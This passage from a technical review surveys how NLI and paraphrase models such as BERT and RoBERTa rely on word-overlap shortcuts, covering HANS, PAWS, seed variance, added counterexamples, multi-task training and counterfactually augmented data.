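BERT's result points to a gap in the training data. ESIM also learned the negated items, but lost 31 points on SNLI. Liu and colleagues regard such a loss as a likely sign that a challenge set covers only a narrow part of a skill. That cannot be the whole explanation here, because the set was the same for both models. ESIM's tendency to lose what it had learned must also matter. Stronger models can have this problem too. In *Is My Model Using The Right Evidence?* (2021), a large RoBERTa model for reasoning about tables improved on altered items after inoculation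 with 100 to 300 examples, but got worse on the original tests.

### What a closed gap shows

Even when a model recovers on the challenge set and keeps its original accuracy, it may have learned very little. Naik and colleagues retrained a simple recurrent network on MNLI plus a copy of every training example with "and false is not true" added. Its accuracy on the negation test rose from 51.4% to 68.9%, close to its 70.2% on ordinary items. When they changed the added phrase to "green is not red", it scored 49.0%, which showed that the network had learned to ignore only one particular phrase.

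Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019), in *Diversify Your Datasets*, turned this check into a method. They inoculate a model with one kind of example and test it on another kind that needs the same skill. BERT trained on MNLI scored 39.8% on their items with "more than" and "less than". After further training on about 10,000 such examples, it seemed to have mastered them. By Liu and colleagues' reasoning, this would mean that BERT had failed only because MNLI lacked such examples. But when the training items used only numbers from 30 to 49, BERT stayed below 70% on numbers from 60 to 79 or from 200 to 299, even after 20,000 examples. Rozen and colleagues suspect that it had mostly memorised which numbers in the narrow range were larger than others.

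BERT did better on sentences such as "I baked him a cake" and "I baked a cake for him". Training on one verb helped it with others, though training on simple sentences helped less with complex ones. So the same model can learn a fairly general rule in one case and a list of special cases in another, and both would pass an ordinary inoculation test.

The 10,000 examples also matter for interpreting the failures. Liu and colleagues stopped at 1,000, so a model that did not improve on spelling errors may only have needed more examples.

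Geiger, Cases and colleagues (2019), in *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference*, avoid this uncertainty by checking the training data before the test. They call a test fair if the training data would let a simple learner, which knows the structure of the problem and memorises the result of each step, get every test item right. Suppose the task is to work out whether statements of the form "if A then B" or "if A then not B" are true, where A and B can each be true or false. There are eight such statements, but four can be enough for training:

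| A | Second part | Value of the second part |
|---|---|---|
| true | false | false |
| true | not false | true |
| false | not true | false |
| false | true | true |

These statements show "not" applied to both truth values and "if" applied to all four combinations, so the other four statements require nothing that these don't show. Ordinary neural networks still failed on artificial NLI data that met this standard. Only networks designed for the task did well, and even they made mistakes. Missing data cannot explain those failures. Nobody can guarantee that MNLI meets the same standard, because nobody can list every step needed to understand an English sentence.

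### The same training, repeated 100 times

In inoculation, a score is attributed to a model's design and its data, but chance also affects it. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, finetuned BERT on MNLI 100 times. The runs began with the same pretrained parameters and differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting values of the small classifier on top of BERT. On MNLI, all 100 runs scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and pairs of runs agreed on an average of 93.1% of the labels. On HANS, some results varied far more. The table gives accuracy in percent on non-entailed items.

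| HANS items | Lowest | Highest | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All lexical overlap items | 5 | 55 | 28 | 12 |
| – subject and object swapped | 0 | 66 | 19 | 17 |
| – with a prepositional phrase | 4 | 76 | 41 | 18 |
| – passives | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| All subsequence items | 1 | 14 | 5 | 2 |
| All constituent items | 3 | 24 | 13 | 4 |

In the original HANS experiment, BERT scored 0% on sentences with the subject and object swapped, as low as in any of the 100 later runs. A researcher with a luckier run could have reported 66% and concluded that BERT could distinguish subjects from objects to a modest degree. The failure on passives is much more reliable, because no run scored above 4%.

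The training data and architecture were the same in every run, so neither can explain the difference between 0% and 66%. McCoy and colleagues suggest that many solutions fit MNLI about equally well, and that small random differences early in training determine which one a model reaches.

Juneja and colleagues blended the parameters of these same runs and found two clusters separated by a region of higher loss. More training does not reliably move a model from one cluster to the other. When the researchers followed models during training on the similar task of detecting paraphrases, some of the weaker models near the boundary drifted towards the better cluster, but those near the centre of the weaker cluster moved further in.

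In *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023) looked for where in the network the two kinds of run differ by joining the early layers of one run to the later layers of another and measuring accuracy on MNLI. Joining a run that did well on lexical overlap to one that did badly barely reduced accuracy until the first run supplied more than about three quarters of the layers. The runs therefore seem to process sentences similarly until the last few layers. Even the better runs reached only about 50% on the lexical overlap items.

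This variation makes it risky to judge a fix from one run. Suppose a researcher trains one BERT model with a fix that does nothing and one without it, then compares their scores on the lexical overlap items. With a standard deviation of 12 points for each run, the difference between them has a standard deviation of $12\sqrt{2} \approx 17$ points. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the useless fix will seem to gain at least 17 points about one time in six. For an 80% chance of detecting a real gain of $\delta$ points at the usual 5% significance level, the number of runs needed with and without the fix is approximately

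$$n \approx \frac{16\sigma^2}{\delta^2},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation. A gain of 10 points would take about 23 runs of each kind, and a gain of 5 points about 92.

Results from newer language models also vary between training runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated a finetuning run with three random seeds, the numbers that fix a program's random choices, and had to abandon five conclusions already written down. The paper estimates that confirming its largest effect on accuracy, 6.3 points, would take about 11 runs per condition, and that confirming an effect of 3.2 points would take about 40. Other measurements, including the length of the models' reasoning, barely changed between seeds.

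An effect can also have the same direction in every training run even if its size varies. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), finetuning a small Llama model made it substantially more harmful in all five runs on the same data, but the harmfulness scores varied between 0.73 and 0.82.

Repeating only the finetuning may miss most of the variation between models. McCoy and colleagues suspected that their models would have differed even more if they had also repeated BERT's pretraining. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) supports this. In its grid of 7 pretraining seeds and 14 finetuning seeds, the pretraining seed explained 89.9% of the variance in how well models generalised. That share is probably too high, because the researchers chose the seven seeds to cover the full range of results. But pretraining also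 mattered more than finetuning in a repeat test with 43 randomly chosen pretraining seeds.

### Old failures and current models

Even with a sound challenge set and many runs, a failure is evidence only about the models tested. Bowman (2021) warns in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* that researchers often cite the failures of old models as limits of the whole field. For example, papers from 2020 cited a 2017 test of reading comprehension as evidence about "current" systems, although models from 2019 made only about half as many errors on it. Bowman also looked at ten randomly chosen papers that analysed pretrained models, all from one 2021 conference. None studied a model released after summer 2019, and five studied only BERT.

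He suggests that anyone who reports a failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best current models, and whether the test was designed to trick it or a similar model. He asks for this only with failures, because developers tend to repeat a success with each new generation of models but have little reason to repeat a failure.

The last part of his rule matters most for test sets built only from items that a particular model gets wrong. That model scores zero by construction, however good it is. HANS does not have this problem, since its items come from templates. The stress tests are an intermediate case, because their categories came from one model's errors but the programs generated the items without using any model's answers.

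In *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks*, Aspillaga, Carvallo and Araujo (2020) directly checked how quickly such results go out of date by giving the same stress tests to three newer models, all finetuned on MNLI. The first row shows the leading model from 2017, and the figures are percentages.

| Model | MNLI | Word overlap | Negation | Length mismatch | Spelling errors |
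|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacked BiLSTM | 74.2 | 47.2 | 39.5 | 48.2 | 51.1 |
| BERT | 86.0 | 61.2 | 57.3 | 83.7 | 79.5 |
| XLNet | 89.2 | 71.0 | 60.0 | 87.2 | 83.5 |
| RoBERTa | 90.0 | 64.3 | 59.0 | 87.5 | 85.3 |

Bowman's warning fits the last two columns well. The 2017 model lost 26 points on length mismatch and 23 on spelling errors, while RoBERTa lost fewer than 5 on either. Not every older model struggled with spelling errors, since a plain recurrent network lost only 5 points on them in the original tests.

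On the other two tests, the 2017 model's failures still predicted those of newer models fairly well. RoBERTa lost 26 points on word overlap and 31 on negation, almost as many as the 2017 model. This roughly fits the diagnosis by Liu and colleagues, who traced both failures to gaps in MNLI, because the newer models were finetuned on the same data. The comparison is imperfect, since the newer models also had a different design and were pretrained on a great deal of extra text. A simple gap in MNLI also may not fully explain the failures. When Aspillaga and colleagues added "and true is true" to the hypothesis several times instead of once, XLNet's accuracy recovered almost to its ordinary level.

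Whether a failure is still relevant depends on its cause as well as its age. The near-zero HANS scores of 2019 are good evidence of what models of that time learned from MNLI, but a model trained differently needs its own test.

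## Adding counterexamples to the finetuning data

If models trained on MNLI rely on word overlap because few training pairs contradict that shortcut, the most direct repair is to add pairs that do. Inoculation by fine-tuning uses a small number of such pairs to diagnose a failure. A repair must also improve the model's accuracy on sentences unlike the added ones and preserve its accuracy where the shortcut gives the right answer.

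### Training on HANS-like pairs

McCoy and colleagues generated 30,000 new pairs using the same 30 sentence types as HANS, without repeating any pair from the HANS test set. They added these pairs to MNLI, which made the training set about 8% larger, and retrained all four of their models. The table gives the results in percent.

| Model | Not entailed: lexical | Not entailed: subsequence | Not entailed: constituent | MNLI before | MNLI after |
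|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 26 | 74 | 100 | 72.4 | 66.0 |
| ESIM | 100 | 100 | 100 | 77.3 | 77.6 |
| SPINN | 90 | 100 | 100 | 67.0 | 63.9 |
| BERT | 100 | 100 | 100 | 84.1 | 84.4 |

All four models still scored at least 92% on each part of the entailed half. ESIM, which had no pretraining, went from about 1% to 100% on the non-entailed half, so its design had not prevented it from telling these sentences apart. DA's design did prevent this, because DA ignores word order.

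The researchers mixed the new pairs with the old ones, which matters because a model trained further on new pairs alone can get worse at the original task. *Evaluating Compositionality in Sentence Embeddings* (Dasgupta, Guo and colleagues, 2018) had compared the two approaches using 40,000 pairs of comparisons, such as "The woman is more cheerful than the man" and "The man is more cheerful than the woman". The model, InferSent, began at 45.4% on the comparisons and 84.8% on SNLI. Further training on the comparisons alone raised its comparison score to 99.8% but cut its SNLI score to 56.4%. Retrained from scratch on both datasets together, it scored over 99% on the comparisons and 85.0% on SNLI.

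### Sentence types left out of training

A model that scores perfectly after training on the same sentence types it is tested on may have only memorised the templates. McCoy and colleagues therefore ran five more experiments, each time leaving 6 of the 30 types out of the added data and testing the models on those six.

For six kinds of sentence, they left out the entailed and non-entailed versions together. The table shows BERT's accuracy on them in percent.

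| Kind of sentence left out | Entailed: MNLI only | Entailed: with added pairs | Not entailed: MNLI only | Not entailed: with added pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premise with a prepositional phrase | 100 | 100 | 25 | 97 |
| Premise with a relative clause | 99 | 100 | 18 | 84 |
| Opening adverb ("certainly", "probably") | 100 | 96 | 8 | 84 |
| Clause after a verb ("remembered", "said") | 99 | 43 | 22 | 98 |
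| Clause after a linking word ("because", "unless") | 100 | 3 | 50 | 100 |
| Main clause next to such a clause | 100 | 97 | 0 | 17 |

BERT learned to handle prepositional phrases, relative clauses and adverbs without seeing them in the added data. With "because" and "unless", it rejected almost every hypothesis, including valid ones it had accepted before the repair, so its 100% accuracy on non-entailed pairs doesn't show that it learned to handle these words.

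The worst result was on passive sentences. "The authors were supported by the tourists" entails "The tourists supported the authors", and BERT had labelled every pair of this kind correctly after training on MNLI alone. When the researchers left these pairs out of the added data, BERT's accuracy on them fell from 100% to 0%. The added data still contained passive premises labelled non-entailment, such as "The senators were helped by the managers" paired with "The senators helped the managers". McCoy and colleagues think BERT had learned a new shortcut, treating any passive premise as a sign of non-entailment.

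Similarly, when the added conjunction examples were all entailed, BERT's accuracy on non-entailed ones fell from 39% to 8%.

McCoy and colleagues also tested BERT on the comparisons from Dasgupta and colleagues, which have a different vocabulary and a sentence pattern absent from HANS. After training on HANS-like pairs, accuracy on non-entailed comparisons rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences, but only from 26% to 33% for long ones. The researchers suggest that length matters because most HANS sentences are short. Accuracy on entailed comparisons stayed at 100%, but in this part of the dataset an entailed hypothesis is a copy of its premise, so a model that had only learned to associate reordered words with non-entailment would also get those right.

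### Swapping subjects and objects

In *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, Min, McCoy and colleagues give two explanations for BERT's failure on HANS, which lead to different predictions about whether the added pairs will change how BERT handles a construction they don't contain.

The *missed connection hypothesis* is that BERT already extracts sentence structure but doesn't use it for NLI, because very few MNLI examples show that it matters. If so, a small number of examples of one construction should be enough to teach BERT to use structure for NLI, and it should improve on other constructions too. The *representational inadequacy hypothesis* is that BERT didn't learn the necessary information about structure in pretraining. It would then need many examples of each construction, and training on one would do little for the others. Each hypothesis could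 be true for different parts of grammar.

To test them, the researchers took hypotheses from MNLI and swapped the subject and object. For example, one new pair had the premise "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos", the hypothesis "16 El Grecos contain this small collection" and the label *neutral*. They made sets of 101, 405 and 1,215 such pairs and trained BERT 15 times with each set. Some of the sentences were odd ("A lot of noise made the carriage"), and some of the labels were doubtful, since if a buyer met a seller, the seller probably also met the buyer. Even so, accuracy on MNLI stayed at 84%.

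Average accuracy on the non-entailed lexical overlap items in HANS rose from 28% to 46% with 101 added pairs, 71% with 405 and 73% with 1,215. (Accuracy on the short comparisons also rose from 28% to 73%, by coincidence.) The table compares BERT trained on MNLI alone with BERT trained on MNLI and the 1,215 pairs.

| HANS items | Not entailed: before | Not entailed: after | Entailed: before | Entailed: after |
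|---|---|---|---|---|
| All lexical overlap items | 28 | 73 | 96 | 77 |
| – subject and object swapped | 19 | 100 | – | – |
| – prepositional phrases | 41 | 89 | 100 | 86 |
| – relative clauses | 33 | 83 | 99 | 89 |
| – conjunctions | 45 | 81 | 83 | 66 |
| – passives | 1 | 13 | 100 | 67 |
| All subsequence items | 5 | 23 | 99 | 85 |
| All constituent items | 13 | 18 | 99 | 97 |

The gains on relative clauses, prepositional phrases and conjunctions support the missed connection hypothesis, because the added pairs covered only the swap. But part of the improvement comes from BERT predicting "non-entailment" more often in general. On the lexical overlap items, its accuracy rose by 45 points where the heuristic gives the wrong label and fell by 19 where it gives the right one, so its average over the two labels rose from 62% to 75%.

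On passives, BERT got worse at distinguishing valid from invalid hypotheses, now accepting 67% of the valid ones and 87% of the invalid ones. Min and colleagues suggest that pretraining may have given BERT only a weak representation of passives, as the representational inadequacy hypothesis would predict. BERT could also have learned a cruder rule, to reject hypotheses that reverse the order of the premise's nouns. That rule would produce these errors because, in HANS, the valid hypothesis for a passive premise reverses the two nouns and the invalid one keeps their order. But it can't explain why BERT improved on relative clauses such as "The actors called the banker who the tourists saw", where the invalid hypothesis "The banker called the tourists" keeps the noun order.

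Other added sets show which properties of the pairs mattered:

- **Scrambled words.** The researchers shuffled both sentences in a pair and gave the pair a random label, to teach BERT that words without an order support no conclusion. Accuracy on the non-entailed lexical overlap items was between 19% and 35%, so this had no clear benefit.
- **The original premise.** Pairing the swapped sentence with its original MNLI premise gave 44% at most. Such a premise often lacks some of the hypothesis words ("There are 16 El Grecos in this small collection" has no "contain"), so many of these pairs don't contradict the overlap heuristic.
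- **Passives.** Rewriting sentences as passives helped much less than swapping, and on the passive items in HANS it gave 1% with the largest set. Min and colleagues suspect that BERT learned to check word order only when it saw a marker such as "by".

Adding 405 pairs that combined swaps with passives, some of them labelled *entailment*, led to lower scores than adding swaps alone on the non-entailed lexical overlap items (64% against 71%) but much higher scores on the entailed ones (92% against 77%). The average was therefore slightly better. The mixed set had only five training runs, so the difference in averages could be chance, but it fits what happened when McCoy and colleagues left out one label.

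### The counterexamples already in MNLI

MNLI already contains some pairs that contradict the overlap heuristic, and pretrained models seem to learn from them. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) trained several models on MNLI with no added examples. A network with BERT's design but no pretraining scored 49.9% on HANS, where always giving the same answer scores 50%. BERT-base scored 62.5% and BERT-large scored 71.4%. RoBERTa, which was pretrained on ten times as much text, scored 74.1% in its base size and 77.1% in its large size.

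Pretrained models apparently generalise from a small number of counterexamples in their finetuning data, rather than from pretraining alone. Tu and colleagues tested this by deleting non-entailed pairs from MNLI, starting with those that had the highest share of hypothesis words also appearing in the premise. Once they had removed 6.4% of the training data, most of the pretrained models scored close to 50% on HANS, no better than the network without pretraining. Removing the same number of random examples did not have this effect.

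The exact number of these counterexamples in MNLI is uncertain. Tu and colleagues count 727 non-entailment pairs whose hypothesis words all occur in the premise. McCoy and colleagues count 261 pairs that contradict the lexical overlap heuristic, which also requires every hypothesis word to be in the premise. The two definitions are almost the same, and neither paper explains why the counts differ. The difference may come from how each program split the text into words or treated capitals and punctuation. Either count is less than 0.2% of the training set. But the deleted pairs made up 6.4% of MNLI, or about 25,000 pairs, so most of them had high overlap without repeating every word, and the models may have learned from these too.

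Tu and colleagues conclude that current models "do not extrapolate to unseen patterns". The transfer from swapped subjects to relative clauses seems to conflict with this, but the swapped pairs may have reinforced patterns already present in MNLI. Tu and colleagues count 727 counterexamples in MNLI, 85% of them of the lexical overlap kind, where the swaps helped most. Removing MNLI's own counterexamples before adding new ones would show whether this explanation is right, but neither experiment did so.

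A model also takes longer to learn from rare examples. BERT's accuracy on MNLI levelled off after about three epochs, or passes through the training data, while its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. BERT's loss on non-entailed pairs with at least 80% overlap took more than 15 epochs to approach zero. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) also reports that finetuning BERT for more than ten epochs significantly improves its HANS scores. Developers who stop training when the ordinary test score levels off may therefore stop before the model has learned from the counterexamples.

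### A harder set of counterexamples

The examples in HANS come from a few templates, so it may make the repair look easier than it is. PAWS, short for Paraphrase Adversaries from Word Scrambling, tests a similar shortcut on more varied sentences. The task is to decide whether two sentences mean the same thing, and the shortcut is to answer yes if they contain the same words. For example, "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York" contain the same words but describe opposite journeys.

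Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) built *PAWS* from Quora questions and Wikipedia sentences. A program swapped words of the same type, such as two place names, and kept the results that a language model scored as natural. Annotators then corrected or rejected the new sentences, and five raters judged whether each one was a paraphrase of its original. Because swapping mostly changes the meaning, Zhang et al. also translated Wikipedia sentences into German and back, which usually preserves it. They used only pairs on which at least four raters agreed.

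BERT trained on Quora Question Pairs (QQP), an ordinary paraphrase dataset, scored 90.5% on QQP but 33.5% on the Quora part of PAWS. After Zhang and colleagues added 11,988 PAWS pairs to the training data, its PAWS score rose to 85.0% and its QQP score stayed at 90.5%. The improvement is real but smaller than it looks, because about 69% of the Quora pairs in PAWS are not paraphrases, so always answering "no" would score that much. Of the six models the researchers retrained, only BERT and a network called DIIN scored higher than that.

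Both models' learning curves were still rising when all 11,988 pairs had been used. The improvement also carried over only partly to pairs from a new source. DIIN's area under the precision–recall curve (100 is perfect) on the Wikipedia pairs was 46.0 after training on QQP alone, 70.5 with added Quora pairs, and 92.9 with added Wikipedia pairs.

Tu and colleagues found that pretraining did little to improve scores on PAWS. When they trained on QQP alone, their pretrained models scored between 36.1% and 42.6% on the Quora pairs, compared with 40.6% for the network without pretraining. QQP has 247 counterexamples of the PAWS kind, fewer than MNLI has for HANS. The PAWS sentences are also harder. The longer one in each pair averages 20.7 words, compared with 9.2 in HANS, and has a more complex structure. When they trained directly on about 12,000 examples from each set, every model quickly reached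 100% on HANS but struggled to reach 90% on PAWS.

### Training on several tasks at once

Someone adding counterexamples by hand has to know the shortcut and write examples that break it. Tu and colleagues tried to avoid this with multi-task learning, which trains one model on several datasets together. The datasets share the pretrained network, but each has its own final layer for choosing a label. The extra datasets were SNLI, QQP and PAWS when the main task was MNLI, and MNLI, SNLI and HANS when it was QQP. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs.

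| Main task | Test | Model | Trained on one task | Trained on several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | HANS | BERT | 62.5 | 68.2 |
| MNLI | HANS | RoBERTa | 74.1 | 72.8 |
| QQP | PAWS (Quora) | BERT | 36.1 | 45.9 |
| QQP | PAWS (Quora) | RoBERTa | 42.6 | 51.7 |
| QQP | PAWS (Wikipedia) | BERT | 46.9 | 52.0 |
| QQP | PAWS (Wikipedia) | RoBERTa | 49.6 | 57.7 |

All five gains are statistically significant, while RoBERTa's small drop on HANS is not. Scores on the ordinary tests changed by one point at most. But on the Quora pairs, both models still score far below the 69% they would get by always answering "no".

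MNLI contributed more than HANS to the gain on PAWS, even though the HANS pairs contradict much the same shortcut. Removing MNLI from the mix lowered BERT's PAWS score by 3.6 points, while removing HANS lowered it by only 0.6. The counterexamples within MNLI don't explain the larger drop, because deleting all 727 of them had about the same effect as deleting 727 random MNLI pairs.

The counterexamples in QQP mattered much more. When the researchers deleted 228 of them, BERT's score fell from 45.9% to 38.2%, almost back to its level without multi-task training. Deleting 228 random QQP pairs only lowered the score to 44.3%. Multi-task training had helped BERT learn from the few counterexamples in its main dataset but could not replace them.

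The uneven gains on HANS fit this explanation. BERT improved from 75.8% to 89.5% on lexical overlap items, the most common kind among MNLI's counterexamples, but only from 59.1% to 61.9% on constituent items and from 52.7% to 53.1% on subsequence items.

### Changing the model instead

Researchers have also tried to improve HANS scores by changing the model or selecting from its existing training data. *Generalization in NLI* (Bhargava, Drozd and Rogers, 2021) reports both failed and successful attempts. The table gives accuracy in percent with a standard training program. The three modifications to BERT-base had one run each, and the unmodified models had three.

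| Model | Change | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | none | 83.7 | 54.0 |
| BERT-base | read the premise and hypothesis separately | 58.9 | 52.8 |
| BERT-base | subtract features that a simple word-based model uses (HEX) | 56.3 | 50.6 |
| BERT-base | train small added layers and leave the rest fixed (adapters) | 82.6 | 51.0 |
| BERT-large | larger model | 85.9 | 72.0 |
| RoBERTa-large | larger model, more pretraining text | 90.3 | 80.0 |

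The three modifications were meant to make the model learn more general rules, but none improved on ordinary finetuning. Larger models with longer finetuning did best, but size alone isn't enough. BERT-medium, with 42 million parameters, scored 51.0%, while ALBERT-base, which reuses the same parameters in every layer and has only 11 million, scored 66.6%.

Bhargava and colleagues also trained models on subsets of MNLI, chosen by how confident a model had been in the correct label during earlier training. RoBERTa-large did well on both MNLI and HANS when trained on about a quarter of the data, including many difficult examples. Adding another 13% ruined its HANS performance. They found no such subset for BERT-base, perhaps because MNLI has too few counterexamples for a selection method to find reliably.

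All these comparisons need caution because the training program had a large effect on the scores. The unmodified BERT-base averaged 69% on HANS over 16 runs with the researchers' own program, 15 points more than the same architecture with the standard program. The researchers suggest that a difference in batch size, the number of examples the model processes before each update, may partly explain the larger variation between runs. The original failure still occurs with newer software. In 2026, Ravuru and Srivastava trained BERT on MNLI in the ordinary way, and it scored 10%, 1% and 5% on the three non-entailed parts of HANS.

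A better HANS score also didn't mean that the heuristic was gone. Bhargava and colleagues trained BERT and RoBERTa for four epochs, then inserted random characters into 30% of the content words in the examples that were hardest for the models. Although this should have weakened the effect of word overlap, the models became more accurate on entailed pairs, by 18 and 12 points respectively, and less accurate on contradictions, by 29 and 8. The models seemed to default to predicting "entailment" when the sentences became harder to read.

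### How many counterexamples, and of what kind

The number of counterexamples needed depends on how easily the model can extract the intended feature. Jha, Lovering and Pavlick (2020), in *Does Data Augmentation Improve Generalization in NLP?*, studied this with an artificial task. A small network without pretraining read ten numbers and had to answer 1 if the intended feature was present and 0 otherwise. The easiest intended feature was a 1 anywhere in the sequence, and the hardest was two identical numbers side by side. In the original 200,000 examples, the number 2 appeared exactly when the intended feature did, so checking for a 2 was a perfect shortcut.

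They then added up to 100,000 examples of each of two kinds:

| Added example | Correct answer | Equivalent in NLI |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut present, intended feature absent | 0 | High overlap, not entailed |
| Intended feature present, shortcut absent | 1 | Low overlap, entailed |

For the easiest feature, the network learned the right rule even with only one example of the first kind for every 10,000 that followed the shortcut. For the hardest feature, equal numbers of the two were not enough. The network stopped relying on the 2, but it used the intended feature properly only when the training data also contained many examples of the second kind.

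Adding a small number of counterexamples could replace one shortcut with another. As Jha and colleagues added up to about 2,000 examples of the second kind (1% of the data), the network moved from "no 2 means 0" to "no 2 means 1". Its accuracy rose on one group of test items and fell on another. Accuracy improved on all groups together only with larger additions. On a test limited to the items that the repair targets, accuracy would have risen steadily throughout.

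BERT needed far fewer examples. With 405 swapped pairs, about 0.1% of MNLI, it learned to reject every swap in HANS. Pretraining probably accounts for much of this. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) describes a 2021 study by Lovering and colleagues, which found that two things predict a feature's influence on a model: how easy the feature is to extract after pretraining, and how much evidence the finetuning data give for it. So no single number of counterexamples will work for every shortcut. A few hundred were enough for subject-object swaps, three times as many did not fix passives, and BERT still had more to learn from PAWS after 12,000.

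*Tülu 3*, a newer open language model, tends to write "I hope it is correct" when answering two-part mathematics questions. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) traces this habit to the model's finetuning data, where the phrase accompanies such questions. Changing the number of training examples with and without the phrase changed how often the model used it, and the phrase disappeared completely when no training example contained it. Although this habit affects the wording of answers rather than their correctness, the result suggests that counterexamples may make a shortcut rarer without eliminating it.

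The kind of counterexample matters at least as much as the number. The useful ones broke the overlap rule completely, as the swapped sentences did when paired with their originals. Each construction also needs examples with both labels, or the model may learn to predict the label from the construction alone, as BERT did with passives. Some of the entailed examples should have low overlap. HANS-like data contain no such examples, so they can't correct the bias against low-overlap entailment that Rajaee and colleagues found. A program can easily generate high-overlap pairs that are not entailed, but Jha and colleagues point out that creating low-overlap entailed pairs probably takes human work.

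Even well-chosen counterexamples cover only what their writers thought of. Similarly, *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) reports that the benefit of label-flipping edits depends on which features the editors changed. *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models* (2026) presents a method for users who cannot retrain a model. They edit the shortcut in the input in several ways and combine the model's answers. This substantially reduces reliance on the shortcut, but the user must still know in advance what the shortcut is and which values it can take.

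## Making the finetuning data more varied

Unlike targeted counterexamples, more varied finetuning data could weaken shortcuts that nobody has noticed, as long as accidental clues no longer predict the label in that data.

### Editing an example until its label changes

People make counterfactually augmented data by editing existing examples just enough to change the correct label, then adding the edited copies to the training set. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, hired crowdworkers to edit film reviews and SNLI pairs this way. Each revised text had to fit its new label, stay coherent and contain no unnecessary changes. Contrast sets apply the same kind of edit to test examples.

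In one SNLI pair, the premise describes a woman washing dishes on a river bank, and the hypothesis is "A woman washes dishes in the river while camping". The label is *neutral* because the premise doesn't mention camping. A worker deleted "while camping", which changed the label to *entailment*. For each pair, workers revised the hypothesis to fit each of the other two labels, then did the same with the premise, producing four new pairs. Other workers checked the results, and the researchers discarded about 9% of the data. The final training set has about 8,300 pairs, a fifth of them original.

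The method should work because the edited copy keeps everything except what determines the label. Suppose that a share $p$ of the reviews containing the word "horror" are positive. If the editors never touch that word, every edited copy also contains it but has the opposite label, so a share $1-p$ of the copies are positive. In the combined data, the share is

$$\frac{p + (1-p)}{2} = \frac{1}{2}.$$

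The same is true of every word that editors leave alone, so nobody needs to list the shortcuts in advance. Word-based classifiers trained on the original reviews treated "romantic" as a sign of a positive review and "horror" as a sign of a negative one. Neither word predicted the label once the training data included the revised reviews.

For film reviews, the benefit carried over to text from other sources. BERT trained on 3,400 original and revised reviews scored 85.1% on Amazon product reviews, while BERT trained on 3,400 original reviews scored 80.0%. The model trained on the mixed set also scored about four points higher on both Twitter posts and Yelp reviews.

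The NLI results need more care. The table gives BERT's accuracy in percent.

| Training data | SNLI | Revised premises | Revised hypotheses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,670 original pairs | 72.2 | 39.7 | 59.5 |
| 8,300 original pairs | 77.8 | 44.6 | 66.1 |
| 8,300 original and revised pairs | 73.5 | 64.6 | 69.6 |
| 500,000 original pairs | 90.4 | 54.3 | 74.3 |

A model that uses only the hypothesis does badly on revised premises, because the same hypothesis appears with two different labels. Training on revised data gave 20 points higher accuracy on these items than training on the same number of ordinary pairs, and even 500,000 ordinary pairs gave lower accuracy than the revised data. But the same workers produced the revised training and test items under the same instructions, so the test items are in-distribution for a model trained on the revised data.

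Kaushik and colleagues also trained a network on hypotheses alone. It scored 60.2% on SNLI after training on 8,300 original pairs and 44.0% after training on the mixed set. The drop confirms that the hypothesis had become less informative, which is expected because three of the five versions of each pair share a hypothesis but have different labels. The drop doesn't show that a model given both sentences will do better on data from other sources.

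### The same number of ordinary examples

Huang, Liu and Bowman (2020), in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*, tested this. They trained RoBERTa separately on the 8,300 augmented pairs, 8,300 ordinary SNLI pairs, and the 1,700 original pairs the workers had started from. They trained on each set 20 times with different settings and compared the median scores.

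On MNLI, models finetuned on the augmented set did better than those finetuned on the 1,700 originals, but no better than those finetuned on 8,300 ordinary pairs. So the edits apparently helped only by adding more data. If editing an example takes a worker as long as writing a new one, as the researchers assume, spending the money on ordinary examples would help just as much.

MNLI is a lenient test for this purpose because its crowdworkers had much the same habits as SNLI's, so removing the resulting shortcuts might not improve accuracy on it much. But the augmented set had no clear advantage on most of the stress tests either. On the negation test it did worse than both the other sets, including the 1,700 originals alone, so the edits did harm there. None of the models got more than 3% on HANS, a score that presumably covers only its non-entailed half.

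A count of distinct words and word sequences suggests why the edited pairs taught so little:

| Length of sequence | 8,300 ordinary pairs | 8,300 augmented pairs | 1,700 original pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 6,200 | 4,800 | 3,500 |
| 2 words | 30,400 | 21,600 | 13,000 |
| 3 words | 52,300 | 36,300 | 19,900 |
| 4 words | 60,200 | 42,500 | 21,500 |

The augmented set has about 70% as many distinct four-word sequences as the ordinary set of the same size. This is a direct result of minimal editing, because the rule that keeps accidental clues fixed also makes the copies repeat most of the original text. The counts are consistent with the results on MNLI, but Huang and colleagues did not vary diversity separately to test whether it caused those results.

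### Features that nobody edits

*An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, by Joshi and He, gives another explanation: the edits can also teach a model to ignore features that matter. A talk by He, *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in NLP* (2022), illustrates this with two reviews, "The book is good" and "The movie is boring". An editor turns the first into "The book is not good" and the second into "The movie is fascinating". A simple classifier that gives each word a weight, positive or negative, learns the following:

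| Word | Weight from the originals | Weight with the edits |
|---|---|---|
| book | +1 | 0 |
| movie | −1 | 0 |
| good | +1 | 0 |
| boring | −1 | −0.5 |
| fascinating | 0 | +0.5 |
| not | 0 | −0.5 |

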